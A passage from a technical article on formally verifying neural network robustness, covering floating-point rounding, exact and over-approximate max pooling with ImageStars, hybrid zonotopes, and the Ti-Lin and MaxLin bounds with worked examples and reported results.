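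In their paper on the NNV toolbox, Tran and colleagues describe the same advantage for neural networks that control physical systems. Star sets preserve the relationship between the system's state and the control inputs because the same predicate variables define both.

Residual blocks usually contain ReLU layers too, which complicates adding the branches. Over-approximating ReLU adds new variables in one branch. The other branch does not depend on them, so its generators for those variables are zero, and the addition introduces no further over-approximation. In exact analysis, ReLU may instead split one branch into several ImageStars, each with extra constraints on the α's. The sum for each piece must keep those constraints, or it would combine the piece with images that do not belong to it. If both branches split, the program has to combine every piece of one with every piece of the other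 and discard the pairs whose constraints contradict each other.

NNV has an addition layer for residual connections. According to Ladner and colleagues, nnenum already used ImageStars for linear layers but added "some support for residual connections" only in 2026.

### What rounding does to the word "exact"

All of these results are exact for real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. The layer as executed is therefore only approximately affine, and its output can depend on the order of the additions.

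*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision, which stores 53 binary digits, a computer that works from left to right and rounds down gets 0. The 1 is lost in the first addition because the next number the format can store after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. Subtracting first would give the correct answer, 1.

Floating-point rounding can invalidate a proof that assumes real arithmetic. Suppose a layer adds 2⁵³ to a pixel value between 0.6 and 1, then subtracts it again. In real arithmetic the layer changes nothing, so the analysis proves that the output is always at least 0.6. In double precision, the computer rounds the sum to 2⁵³ for every input in this range, so the output is always 0.

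Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors are usually much smaller. In single precision, the relative error of one operation is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The error in a sum of n products is at most about n times that, relative to the sum of the products' absolute values. This limit is about 0.00016% for the 27 products in VGG's first layer and 0.15% for the 25,088 products in its first fully connected layer. Actual errors are typically well below these limits because many of the individual rounding errors cancel.

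Even small errors matter when the input set is tiny, as with the DeepFool segments described earlier. If the attack changes a pixel value by 10, that value varies by at most 0.000002 within the segment. Single-precision numbers between 128 and 256 are about 0.000015 apart, so a pixel value in that range would be stored as at most two numbers across the segment. Rounding inside the network could affect the scores as much as moving from one end of the segment to the other.

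Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point numerical error can be exploited. They efficiently searched a network that someone else had trained for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims of robustness. They also designed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. The search is more worrying for ordinary users because it did not require a specially built network.

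Rounding also varies from one computer to another. *TAO* (2025) attributes differences between runs to changes in the order of additions, the merging of several operations into one, and the scheduling of parallel work. Merging batch normalization into a convolution, for example, doesn't change the result in real arithmetic but may change its last digits when computed. A verifier that merges them may therefore analyse a slightly different computation from the one that runs.

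A verifier can account for rounding by bounding the error and enlarging the set by that bound. In an ImageStar, this could add a generator for every output value of every layer, which would soon require too much computation for a large network. Calculating how far rounding could shift the final scores, and requiring the correct label to lead by more than that, takes less computation. Both methods give up exactness to guarantee a result for the network as it runs. PyRAT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU, according to its developers.

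Earlier editions of the competition allowed counterexamples to violate the problem's constraints slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Under the stricter 2026 rule that Ladner and colleagues describe, a counterexample must satisfy the input constraints exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot count against another tool's proof.

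## Max pooling computed exactly by splitting into cases

Max pooling a single image takes a few comparisons per window, but in an ImageStar, a window's largest value can be in different positions for different images. Exact analysis therefore splits the ImageStar into pieces so that within a piece, each window's largest value is in the same position for all images. On each piece the layer only copies values, so it is affine.

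### A window whose largest value changes

The 4 × 4 example has the value 4 + α in row 1, column 2, with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. Pooling over 2 × 2 windows with stride 2 divides the image into four windows:

```
0  4+α  |  1  2
2   3   |  2  3
--------+------
1   3   |  1  2
2   1   |  3  2
```

The top left window holds 0, 4 + α, 2 and 3. Because 3 exceeds both 0 and 2, the largest value is 4 + α when α ≥ −1 and 3 when α ≤ −1. The other three windows don't contain α, and the largest value in each is 3.

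Tran and colleagues therefore split the set at α = −1 into two ImageStars:

- For −1 ≤ α ≤ 2, the output has the rows (4 + α, 3) and (3, 3).
- For −2 ≤ α ≤ −1, the output has the rows (3, 3) and (3, 3).

The piece with α ≤ −1 comes from the images whose value in row 1, column 2 is between 2 and 3. All of these images give the same output, so the piece's generator contains only zeros.

That output also belongs to the other piece, at α = −1, so the reachable set in this example is a single straight segment. With more windows, the set usually bends. Suppose the largest value is max(α, 0) in one window and max(α, 1) in another. As α rises from −2 to 2, the pair of outputs stays at (0, 1) until α = 0, moves to (1, 1) at α = 1, and then moves diagonally to (2, 2), tracing a bent line that no single ImageStar can represent exactly.

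*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes Planet, a verifier older than ImageStars that also splits max pooling into cases by the position of the largest value. Planet uses the cases to guide a solver's search, while the ImageStar method computes the set of outputs for every case.

### The algorithm

The published algorithm takes an ImageStar and the layer's settings, and returns a list of ImageStars. It has six steps.

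1. Add any padding, as a border of zeros around the anchor and every generator.
2. Work out the size of the output and where each window starts, and create an empty basis array for the output.
3. In each window, find the max-point candidates, meaning the values that are the largest for at least one image in the set.
4. If a window has one candidate, copy its anchor value and its m generator values into the output's basis array.
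5. If a window has several candidates, add its position to a list.
6. Start with one ImageStar that has the copied values and the original predicate. For each position on the list, replace every ImageStar made so far with one new ImageStar per candidate.

Each new ImageStar in step 6 needs constraints under which its candidate is the largest. Let one candidate have anchor value a₀ and generator values a₁, …, aₘ, and let another have b₀ and b₁, …, bₘ. The first is at least as large as the second when

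(b₁ − a₁)α₁ + … + (bₘ − aₘ)αₘ ≤ a₀ − b₀.

This constraint is linear, so it adds one row to C and d in the predicate. For example, 4 + α ≥ 3 becomes −α ≤ 1, and 3 ≥ 4 + α becomes α ≤ −1.

A window with q candidates adds q − 1 constraints to each new piece, but no predicate variables. The constraints only need to compare one candidate with the others, because some candidate always equals the window's maximum.

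### Finding the candidates

Most of this algorithm's work is in step 3. Solving LPs to find the exact range of every pixel value would take too long. For a 224 × 224 × 32 array, which has about 1.6 million pixel values, Tran and colleagues estimate that this would take about 10 hours at 0.01 seconds per LP.

The method instead starts with the quick estimate from each variable's bounds. A value cannot be the largest if its upper estimate is below another value's lower estimate. The top left window contains 0, 2, 3, and a value between 2 and 6. The largest lower bound is 3, so the estimate rules out 0 and 2 without solving an LP. It rules out most values.

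Comparing ranges does not always show which values in a window can be the maximum. If a window contains α and α + 1, with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2, the ranges are −2 to 2 and −1 to 3. They overlap, although α + 1 is always larger. A reliable test checks whether some choice of the predicate variables satisfies the predicate and makes a given value at least as large as all the other remaining candidates. This takes one LP per value.

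To rule out every value that cannot be the maximum, the test has to compare each value with all the others in the window at once. Take a window with the values α, −α and −0.1. The value −0.1 exceeds α when α is below −0.1, and it exceeds −α when α is above 0.1, but it never exceeds both, because one of them is always zero or more. A program that compared values only in pairs would keep −0.1 as a candidate and later create an empty piece for it. This would be unnecessary work, though the result would still be correct.

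### Ties and empty pieces

The two pieces in the 4 × 4 example share the point α = −1, where 4 + α equals 3. This overlap is harmless because both pieces give the same output there. Assigning the point to only one piece would be difficult because it requires a strict inequality, which ordinary LPs do not allow.

Ties that hold for every image in the set are a bigger problem, because both values count as candidates and splitting on them gives two identical ImageStars. Such ties are common after a ReLU layer, which outputs many zeros. A 2 × 2 window that is zero throughout the set has four tied values, so four such windows could turn one ImageStar into 256 identical copies. The program can avoid this by keeping only one of the tied values. Two values with the same anchor and generator entries are always equal, so the program can detect such a tie without solving an LP.

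Using a stride of 1 in the 4 × 4 example shows both kinds of tie. The output is now 3 × 3, and the changed value falls in two windows, each with 4 + α and 3 as candidates. Splitting on one window and then on the other gives four pieces:

| Largest in one window | Largest in the other | Range of α |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + α | 4 + α | −1 to 2 |
| 4 + α | 3 | −1 only |
| 3 | 4 + α | −1 only |
| 3 | 3 | −2 to −1 |

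The two middle pieces are redundant because their only output is already in the other two. Three more windows each contain two 3s that tie for every image. A program that kept all tied candidates would return 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 ImageStars, although two are enough.

Some combinations of candidates are impossible. In the bent line example, one window has the candidates α and 0, and the other has α and 1. For 0 to be the largest in the first window and α the largest in the second, α would have to be at most 0 and at least 1, so that piece is empty.

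An empty piece has no outputs, so it cannot contain a misclassification. But if the program keeps it, every later layer has to process it, and later windows may split it again. The published pseudocode stores each new ImageStar without checking whether it is empty. One LP per new piece is enough to check this, and discarding an empty piece early also prevents any further pieces from being split from it.

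### When padding with zeros is safe

Padding with zeros can change the result of max pooling. Suppose a window at the edge of the image covers two input values, −3 and −1, and two padded positions. The output is 0 if the padding is zero, but −1 if the layer ignores the padded positions.

Many networks ignore padded values in max pooling. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, pads max pooling layers with minus infinity, which is never the largest value. A verifier that padded such a layer with zeros would analyse a different network. The computed set could then leave out real outputs, so a proof of robustness could be wrong.

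The difference disappears if no value in the layer's input can be negative, because a padded zero then never exceeds a real value. This holds when the pooling layer directly follows a ReLU layer, as in VGG16 and VGG19. A padded zero can still tie with a real zero, so the program should drop the padded position in a tie. If the pooling layer directly follows a convolution or batch normalization layer, its input can be negative, and the verifier has to use the same padding rule as the network.

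### The worst case

Let the pooling windows have p₁ rows and p₂ columns, and let the output have height h, width w and nc channels. Each output value has at most p₁p₂ candidates, and there are h × w × nc output values. If every combination of candidates is possible, the number of pieces is

(p₁p₂)^(h × w × nc).

Tran and colleagues give this as the worst case. For a small image with one 28 × 28 channel, pooling over 2 × 2 windows with stride 2 gives 196 output values, so the worst case is 4¹⁹⁶, which has 119 digits.

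The worst case can occur if every pixel value varies independently over the same range and the windows do not overlap. Any position can then hold the largest value in its window, regardless of the values in the other windows.

Overlapping windows rule out some combinations. Escobar, Gallardo and colleagues (2022), in *Enumeration of max-pooling responses with generalized permutohedra*, counted the possible ones when the inputs can be any real numbers. Take a 3 × 3 input with four overlapping 2 × 2 windows, and number its positions as follows:

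```
1  2  3
4  5  6
7  8  9
```

Suppose the largest values are in position 2 for the top left window, 6 for the top right, 8 for the bottom right and 4 for the bottom left. The top left window also contains position 4, so x₂ ≥ x₄. Similarly, the other windows give x₆ ≥ x₂, x₈ ≥ x₆ and x₄ ≥ x₈. These inequalities form a cycle, so this combination can occur only when all four values are equal.

Escobar and colleagues turn this into a general test. For a given choice of one position per window, they draw an arrow from each chosen position to every other position in the same window. The choice is possible without ties exactly when the arrows form no closed loop. For the 3 × 3 input, their formula gives 150 possible combinations, compared with 4⁴ = 256 if the windows were independent. As the input gets wider, each extra column adds two windows and multiplies the count by about 10.1 instead of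 16, so the count still grows exponentially.

A convolutional layer before the pooling layer does not necessarily reduce these counts. Escobar and colleagues note that they stay the same after any affine layer whose outputs can still vary independently.

### Far fewer pieces with few predicate variables

The worst-case formula depends only on the size of the layer and not on the number of predicate variables, so the bound it gives can be far too high.

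Suppose there is only one predicate variable. Each pixel value is then c₀ + αg, which is a straight line when plotted against α. The maximum of q such lines is a convex curve made of straight parts. Its slope can only increase as α rises, so each line supplies at most one part, and the curve has at most q − 1 bends. With N windows, there are at most N(q − 1) values of α at which the largest position changes in some window. They cut the range of α into at most

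N(q − 1) + 1

pieces. For four windows with four candidates each, this is 13 pieces instead of 256. A layer with 196 windows gives at most 589 pieces, compared with the 119-digit number above.

This count leaves out pieces consisting of a single tie, like the two middle ones in the stride 1 example. It also holds only if the program removes empty pieces. Otherwise, the program creates all 256 combinations in the small example. If it checks for empty pieces after each window, it has at most 1, 4, 7 and 10 pieces before the four splits, so testing four candidates for each piece takes at most 88 LPs in total.

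With m predicate variables, two candidates in a window are equal where

(a₁ − b₁)α₁ + … + (aₘ − bₘ)αₘ = b₀ − a₀.

This equation describes a hyperplane, which is a point for one variable, a line for two and a plane for three. A window with q candidates has q(q − 1)/2 pairs, so N windows give at most H = Nq(q − 1)/2 hyperplanes. Between the hyperplanes, the order of the values in each window stays the same, and so does the position of the largest. A classical result limits the number of regions that H hyperplanes can create to

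C(H, 0) + C(H, 1) + … + C(H, m),

where C(H, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from H.

This bound is too high because a tie between two values only matters if both are the largest in their window. Montúfar, Ren and Zhang (2021), in *Sharp bounds for the number of regions of maxout networks*, proved the best possible bound. A maxout layer computes the maximum of several affine functions for each output. Max pooling on an ImageStar has this form, with the predicate variables as the inputs. For N windows with q candidates each, their bound is

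C(N, 0) + C(N, 1)(q − 1) + C(N, 2)(q − 1)² + … + C(N, m)(q − 1)ᵐ.

With one variable, it reduces to N(q − 1) + 1. The table compares the bounds for four windows with four candidates each.

| Predicate variables | Sharp bound | Hyperplane bound | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 25 | 256 |
| 2 | 67 | 301 | 256 |
| 3 | 175 | 2,325 | 256 |
| 4 | 256 | 12,951 | 256 |

When there are at least as many variables as windows, the sharp bound equals the total number of combinations. For a fixed number of variables, it grows only polynomially with the number of windows. The actual count may be much lower, because the bound covers all values of the variables and the predicate allows only some of them.

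If the windows have different numbers of candidates, each factor q − 1 becomes the number of candidates in that window minus one, so a window with a single candidate contributes nothing. The 4 × 4 example has one window with two candidates and three windows with one, which gives 1 + 1 = 2 pieces. Montúfar and colleagues also show that the number of variables can be replaced by the dimension of the set, so adding generators that are combinations of existing ones does not increase the bound.

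These bounds make exact analysis plausible for the DeepFool segments described earlier, which have a single generator, but much less plausible for sets with more variables. With 196 windows of four candidates each, a set with two variables splits into at most 172,579 pieces, while the limit for 15 variables is about 1.6 × 10²⁹. Exact analysis of a 15-variable set is feasible only if the changes are small enough to leave most windows with one candidate. For example, if five windows have two candidates each and the rest have one, there are at most 32 pieces, however many variables the set has.

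The bounds also cover only one layer. Each piece can split again at the next max pooling or ReLU layer, so the bounds for successive layers multiply. Montúfar and colleagues construct deep maxout networks in which the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

### Rewriting max pooling as ReLUs

A verifier that can only handle affine and ReLU layers can still compute max pooling exactly. The larger of two numbers is

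max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

If a is larger, the ReLU adds the difference and the result is a. Otherwise the ReLU gives zero and the result is b.

A 2 × 2 window needs three ReLUs, because finding the largest of four values takes three comparisons. *CAPM* (2024) arranges them as a chain, where each step compares the next value with the largest one so far. *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) uses a tournament, which compares the values in pairs and then compares the larger values from each pair with each other. The tournament needs two successive layers for a 2 × 2 window and four for a 3 × 3 window, while the chain needs three and eight.

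In the top left window of the 4 × 4 example, the tournament works as follows:

max(0, 4 + α) = 4 + α + ReLU(−4 − α) = 4 + α,

max(2, 3) = 3 + ReLU(−1) = 3,

max(4 + α, 3) = 3 + ReLU(1 + α).

The input −4 − α ranges from −6 to −2, so its ReLU always gives zero. Only the last ReLU's input can be either positive or negative. It changes sign at α = −1, which gives the same two pieces as before.

The term b has to bypass the ReLU, as in a residual connection. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* avoids the bypass because it evaluates verifiers on networks made only of ordinary linear and ReLU layers. If l is a lower bound on b, then b = l + ReLU(b − l), so

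max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − l) + l.

This doubles the number of ReLUs. But b − l is never negative, so the extra ones never cause a split.

The rewritten layer computes the same function, but splitting on its ReLUs can give more pieces. If all four values in a 2 × 2 window can vary independently, splitting on the position of the largest gives four pieces, while splitting on the three ReLUs gives eight, because their inputs can be positive or negative in any combination. In the tournament, for example, the program splits on whether c exceeds d even when a is the largest and the comparison does not affect the output.

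The tournament can make a split that the window doesn't need. Suppose a window holds α, −α, 5 and 0, with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. The largest value is always 5, and the candidate search finds this from the ranges alone, but the tournament would first compare α with −α and split at α = 0. A program can avoid such splits by removing the values that are never the largest before it rewrites the window.

### Keeping the cases in binary variables

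Another exact method describes all the cases at once and leaves the choice between them to a solver. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives an encoding with one binary variable per value in the window. Let y be the window's maximum, u an upper bound on all the values x₁, …, x_q, and lᵢ a lower bound on xᵢ. The constraints are

y ≥ xᵢ for every i,

y ≤ xᵢ + (u − lᵢ)(1 − δᵢ) for every i,

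δ₁ + … + δ_q = 1, with each δᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

Exactly one δᵢ is 1. For that i, the first two constraints force y to equal xᵢ. For every other i, the upper limit on y is at least u, so it has no effect.

In the 4 × 4 example, let δ₁ = 1 mean that 4 + α is chosen as the maximum, and δ₂ = 1 that 3 is. The upper bound u is 6, and the constraints are y ≥ 4 + α, y ≥ 3, y ≤ 4 + α + 4(1 − δ₁), y ≤ 3 + 3(1 − δ₂) and δ₁ + δ₂ = 1. This single list of constraints covers the same two cases as before. Setting δ₁ = 1 gives y = 4 + α, and y ≥ 3 then requires α ≥ −1. Setting δ₂ = 1 gives y = 3, and y ≥ 4 + α then requires α ≤ −1.

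Hybrid zonotopes apply this idea to sets. Like an ImageStar, a hybrid zonotope has a fixed point and generators with variable coefficients. Some coefficients can take any value from −1 to 1, while others can only be −1 or 1. Linear equations may link them. For example, the numbers

3 + 0.5ξ + 2.5η, with −1 ≤ ξ ≤ 1 and η equal to −1 or 1,

run from 0 to 1 when η = −1 and from 5 to 6 when η = 1. No single ImageStar can leave out the gap.

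With k binary variables, a hybrid zonotope can describe up to 2ᵏ convex pieces without listing them. But to check whether a wrong label can score highest, a verifier must solve a mixed-integer program, which is an LP with some variables restricted to whole numbers. In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

In *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu apply hybrid zonotopes to convolutional networks. They express a max pooling layer as a fully connected layer with maxout outputs and represent each output by a hybrid zonotope. They state that their method gives the exact reachable set when all of its approximations are switched off.

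Their formula for max pooling does not quite support that claim. It computes a separate set for each window and then combines the sets as a Cartesian product, which allows every value from one window to occur with every value from another. For the two windows whose outputs are max(α, 0) and max(α, 1), with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2, the product includes the pair (0, 2), even though the first output is 0 only when α ≤ 0 and the second is 2 only when α = 2. The formula is exact only if the windows vary independently, and otherwise it gives an over-approximation. For ReLU layers, Zhang and Xu keep the link between inputs and outputs, and doing the same for max pooling would make the result exact.

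The program also shrinks the network to keep the number of binary variables manageable. For each neuron, it multiplies the width of the neuron's range by the sum of the absolute weights on its outgoing connections. If the result is below a chosen limit, the program removes the neuron and adds an interval to the next layer that covers everything the neuron could have contributed. In a CIFAR-10 network whose input pixels could each change by up to 0.001, this reduced the first layer from 32,768 neurons to 2,613. The output set is then an over-approximation, unless the limit is zero.

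Zhang and Xu compared their method with α-CROWN, a fast verifier that computes bounds on the scores. They used 1,000 MNIST images for each setting of a brightening attack. With the smallest changes, both methods proved robustness for the same share of images. With the largest, on a small network, their hybrid zonotope method proved robustness for 69.2% of images in an average of 1.75 seconds, and α-CROWN for 67.9% in 0.59 seconds. On a larger network, the figures were 68.8% in 3.60 seconds and 66.7% in 0.66 seconds. They mention no max pooling layers in the test networks, so these results are evidence only about convolutional and ReLU layers.

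## Max pooling enclosed in a single set

When splitting would give too many pieces, the analysis can enclose all the outputs of a max pooling layer in a single ImageStar. For each window with several max-point candidates, this over-approximation adds a new predicate variable β to stand for the window's largest value.

### The new variable and its constraints

In the top left window of the 4 × 4 example, the largest value is either 4 + α or 3, with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. Tran and colleagues write the window's output as β and add three constraints to the predicate:

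β ≥ 4 + α,

β ≥ 3,

β ≤ 6.

The 6 is the largest value any entry in the window can reach. The other three windows each have a maximum of 3, so the output has the rows (β, 3) and (3, 3). Its anchor has a 0 in the top left corner and 3s elsewhere. The generator for α now contains only zeros, and the generator for β has a single 1 in the top left corner.

This set contains every actual output. For any image in the input set, setting β to the true maximum of the window satisfies all the constraints, because that maximum is at least as large as every value in the window and no larger than the window's upper bound. If several windows are ambiguous, we can set every β this way at once.

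The constraints also allow combinations of α and β that never occur. At α = −2, for example, the true maximum is 3, but β can be anything from 3 to 6.

### The published algorithm

The algorithm finds the max-point candidates in the same way as the exact one, then builds one output ImageStar in four steps.

1. Count the ambiguous windows and make room in the basis array for one new generator per window.
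2. For a window with one candidate, copy that candidate's anchor value and generator entries, and put zeros in the new generators.
3. For an ambiguous window, put zeros everywhere except for a 1 in the window's own new generator.
4. Add the constraints on each new variable, and extend the old constraints with zeros in the new columns.

If a value in the window has anchor value c₀ and generator entries g₁, …, gₘ, the constraint that β is at least as large is

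g₁α₁ + … + gₘαₘ − β ≤ −c₀.

The algorithm adds one such row for each of the p₁p₂ values in the window and one for the upper bound, for a total of p₁p₂ + 1 rows, or five for a 2 × 2 window. In the example, the rows for the window's other two values are β ≥ 0 and β ≥ 2, which β ≥ 3 already implies. Rows for values that are not candidates are always redundant, so a window with q candidates needs only q + 1 rows.

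Ten ambiguous windows with two candidates each could split one ImageStar into 1,024 pieces. The over-approximation instead gives one ImageStar with ten more generators and at most 50 more constraints (for 2 × 2 windows).

In the worst case, every window is ambiguous and the layer adds one variable per output value. The first pooling layer of a VGG network outputs a 112 × 112 × 64 array, or 802,816 values. Storing a generator of that size for each new variable would take about 645 billion numbers, or about 5.2 TB, although each generator has only one nonzero entry.

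### How much the constant upper bound loses

We can measure the looseness as an area on a plot of β against α. The true maximum follows a bent line from (−2, 3) to (−1, 3) to (2, 6). The constraints allow everything between this line and the height 6, an area of 3 to the left of α = −1 and 4.5 to the right, for a total of 7.5.

A sloping upper bound is much tighter. The straight line through the two ends is

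β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α,

which leaves a triangle with a base of 1, a height of 3 and an area of 1.5. This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the bent line, so no single ImageStar can do better.

The encoding with binary variables δ from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* falls in between. If the δ's can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary LP, and the upper bound in this example becomes β ≤ (36 + 3α)/7. The area is then about 4.1, and the LP has the δ's as extra variables.

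With the constant bound, β can be large even when α is small. This doesn't enlarge the output set if α affects nothing else. In the 4 × 4 example, β ranges from 3 to 6, as the true maximum does, so the output set is exact despite the area of 7.5. But α usually affects other values too, because a convolution before the pooling layer spreads the effect of each changed pixel over several windows.

Suppose the correct label's lead in a later layer is 5.5 + α − β. With the true maximum, the lead is never below 0.5. The constant bound allows α = −2 and β = 6, which gives a lead of −2.5, so the proof fails. With the sloping bound, the lead is at least 1 + 0.25α, which is never below 0.5, so the proof succeeds.

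The upper bound matters here because β reduces the correct label's lead. If the lead were 5.5 + α + β, the LP would make β as small as possible, and the lower constraints already keep β from falling below the true maximum. When every β adds to the lead, the over-approximation gives the exact minimum over the layer's input set.

### How the loss builds up

With a stride of 1, the changed value in the 4 × 4 example falls in two windows, and both have the maximum max(4 + α, 3). The algorithm gives them separate variables, β₁ and β₂. If the next convolution computes β₁ − β₂, the true result is always 0, but the constant bounds allow any value from −3 to 3, and the sloping bounds allow any value from −0.75 to 0.75.

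Suppose a window in a second pooling layer contains this difference, the constant 1, and some smaller constants. The true maximum is always 1. The constant bounds allow the difference to reach 3, so the algorithm adds another variable ranging from 1 to 3. With the sloping bounds, solving an LP shows that the difference never exceeds 0.75, so 1 is the only candidate for the maximum and the output is exact. Loose bounds in one layer can therefore add variables in the next and loosen its bounds too. VGG networks have five pooling layers in which this can happen.

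Narrower ranges reduce the loss. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), which described max pooling by linear constraints before ImageStars existed, uses LPs to find each neuron's smallest and largest possible values. It then builds tighter constraints from these ranges and can repeat the process. Each round requires solving two LPs per neuron, which is a lot of computation for a large convolutional network.

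### Ti-Lin and MaxLin

Most later work on tighter bounds for max pooling came from a different kind of verifier, such as CNN-Cert and DeepPoly. These verifiers keep one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron, and substitute them back through the layers to the input. They solve no LPs, so the tightness of their results depends heavily on choosing the two bounds well.

Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, proposed a method called Ti-Lin. Let the values in a window be x₁, x₂, …, with ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, numbered so that u₁ is the highest upper bound, u₂ the second highest and u₃ the third. If l₁ is at least u₂, then x₁ is always the maximum. Otherwise, let t be the largest of l₁, l₂ and u₃. The cases in their theorem then combine into one formula:

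β ≤ t + (u₁ − t)/(u₁ − l₁) × (x₁ − l₁) + (u₂ − t)/(u₂ − l₂) × (x₂ − l₂).

If x₂ is constant, the last term is zero.

MaxLin, from Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, has a simpler bound that depends on x₁ alone:

β ≤ u₂ + (u₁ − u₂)/(u₁ − l₁) × (x₁ − l₁).

In the 4 × 4 example, both formulas give 4.5 + 0.75α. They differ when two values in the window vary. Suppose x₁ ranges from 0 to 4, x₂ ranges from 1 to 3, and the other values stay below 1. Ti-Lin gives β ≤ 0.75x₁ + x₂, and MaxLin gives β ≤ 3 + 0.25x₁. Ti-Lin's bound is exact when x₁ and x₂ are both at their lowest, and MaxLin's is exact when they are both at their highest.

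Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*, present Ti-Lin as the bound that encloses the smallest volume. They prove that an upper bound minimizes this volume when its height at the midpoint of all the ranges is as low as possible. For Ti-Lin, that height is (u₁ + u₂)/2. But MaxLin's formula gives the same height, so the two bounds always tie by this measure.

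Max pooling often follows a ReLU layer, which the verifier has already over-approximated, and MaxLin's bound is designed for this case. Xiao and colleagues prove that MaxLin's upper bound is the tightest for the two layers together if the verifier bounds each ReLU from above by a single sloping line. MaxLin uses only one value from the window and never gives it more weight than Ti-Lin does, so it passes on less of any error in the ReLU bounds.

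### What the tighter bounds gained

The 2022 and 2024 papers measured the largest change ε for which a verifier could still prove robustness, averaged over ten images per network. In 2022, Xiao and colleagues tested 13 max pooling networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They reported that Ti-Lin's ε values were up to 235.54% larger than CNN-Cert's and up to 43.14% larger than DeepPoly's, with similar running times.

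The later papers give much lower figures for Ti-Lin. On a four-layer MNIST network, with every pixel value allowed to change independently, Ti-Lin's average radius was 0.02569 in the 2022 paper but 0.01837 in the 2024 one. CNN-Cert's was 0.01318 in both. The later figures are safer to rely on, and in them Ti-Lin's largest gain over CNN-Cert is 69%.

MaxLin did better than CNN-Cert and Ti-Lin in the 2024 tests, which covered networks with 8,080 to 703,512 neurons. Its largest gain was on a five-layer MNIST network, where the average radius was 0.01288 for CNN-Cert, 0.01817 for Ti-Lin and 0.02712 for MaxLin. On the Tiny ImageNet network, MaxLin's radii were only 2% to 4% larger than Ti-Lin's. MaxLin was also up to five times as fast as 3DCertify, which searches among many possible upper bounds. On one network, however, 3DCertify's radius was 1.4% larger than MaxLin's.

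Ti-Lin's bound did better than MaxLin's, reversing the earlier order, when Xiao and colleagues put both into α,β-CROWN in 2025. This verifier splits ReLUs into cases, which removes much of the ReLU error that MaxLin's bound was designed to limit. On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 1 of 14 images with its own max pooling bounds, 8 with MaxLin's and 12 with Ti-Lin's. On the eight-layer network, it proved robustness for no images with any of the three.

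### Bounds on several windows at once

Ti-Lin and MaxLin treat each window separately, so neither can express that β₁ and β₂ are equal in the stride 1 example. *PRIMA* (2021) points out that separate enclosures can be far larger than the best joint one, and that the gap grows exponentially with the number of neurons. PRIMA instead computes joint constraints on small groups of neurons.

*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) describes WraAct, a faster way to compute such joint constraints that also covers max pooling. It handles up to eight input values within ten seconds, which is enough for two separate 2 × 2 windows. The paper reports that WraAct was on average 400 times as fast as the previous best method and produced about half as many constraints. On 100 verification problems, it solved over 40, compared with under 10 for single-neuron bounds, and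 it solved up to 20 more than PRIMA. These results cover several kinds of layer, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from max pooling.

Max pooling can also be rewritten as ReLUs, but the evidence for this approach is mixed. *CAPM*, which does this and bounds the result by solving a related dual problem, reports proving robustness in 98% of cases in one setting, compared with 76% for PRIMA and 73% for DeepPoly. But when Xiao and colleagues rewrote pooling layers this way for other verifiers, the proofs took longer and succeeded less often than with Ti-Lin. CAPM's advantage may therefore come from how it bounds the ReLUs rather than from the rewriting.

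### Adding tighter bounds to an ImageStar

All the upper bounds above are linear in the window's values, which are linear in the predicate variables, so any of these bounds can become a row of the predicate. The lower bounds of Ti-Lin and MaxLin add nothing, because they keep only the value whose range has the highest midpoint. In the 4 × 4 example that gives β ≥ 4 + α, which allows β = 2 at α = −2. The ImageStar already has both this bound and β ≥ 3.

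MaxLin's upper bound can replace the constant one without adding a row, because it never exceeds u₁. Ti-Lin's can exceed u₁, so it has to be an additional row. An ImageStar can include both, while a verifier that keeps one upper bound per neuron has to choose. For the window with x₁ from 0 to 4 and x₂ from 1 to 3, the volume between the true maximum and the upper bound is:

| Upper bound on β | Volume |
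|---|---|
| Constant, β ≤ 4 | 11.7 |
| Ti-Lin | 7.7 |
| MaxLin | 7.7 |
| Ti-Lin and MaxLin together | 5.0 |

When only two values in a window can be the maximum, the two bounds together are the tightest possible using the ranges alone. An ImageStar also records how the values depend on each other, which can tighten the bounds further. If x₁ = α and x₂ = 1 + 0.5α, with α from 0 to 4, both formulas allow β = 3.5 at α = 2. The straight line between the maxima at α = 0 and α = 4 allows only 2.5, and the true maximum is 2. With one predicate variable, this line can be found by computing the window's maximum at each end of the range, but with many variables the set can have far too many corners to check.

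The sloping bounds make the LP only slightly larger. For 100 ambiguous 2 × 2 windows, the published algorithm adds 100 variables and 500 rows. Replacing the constant bound with MaxLin's and adding Ti-Lin's raises the number of added rows to 600, with no further variables. If each window has two candidates, leaving out the redundant rows reduces this to 400, fewer than the published algorithm adds. The sloping rows have more nonzero entries than the constant ones, but no more than the lower constraints can have.

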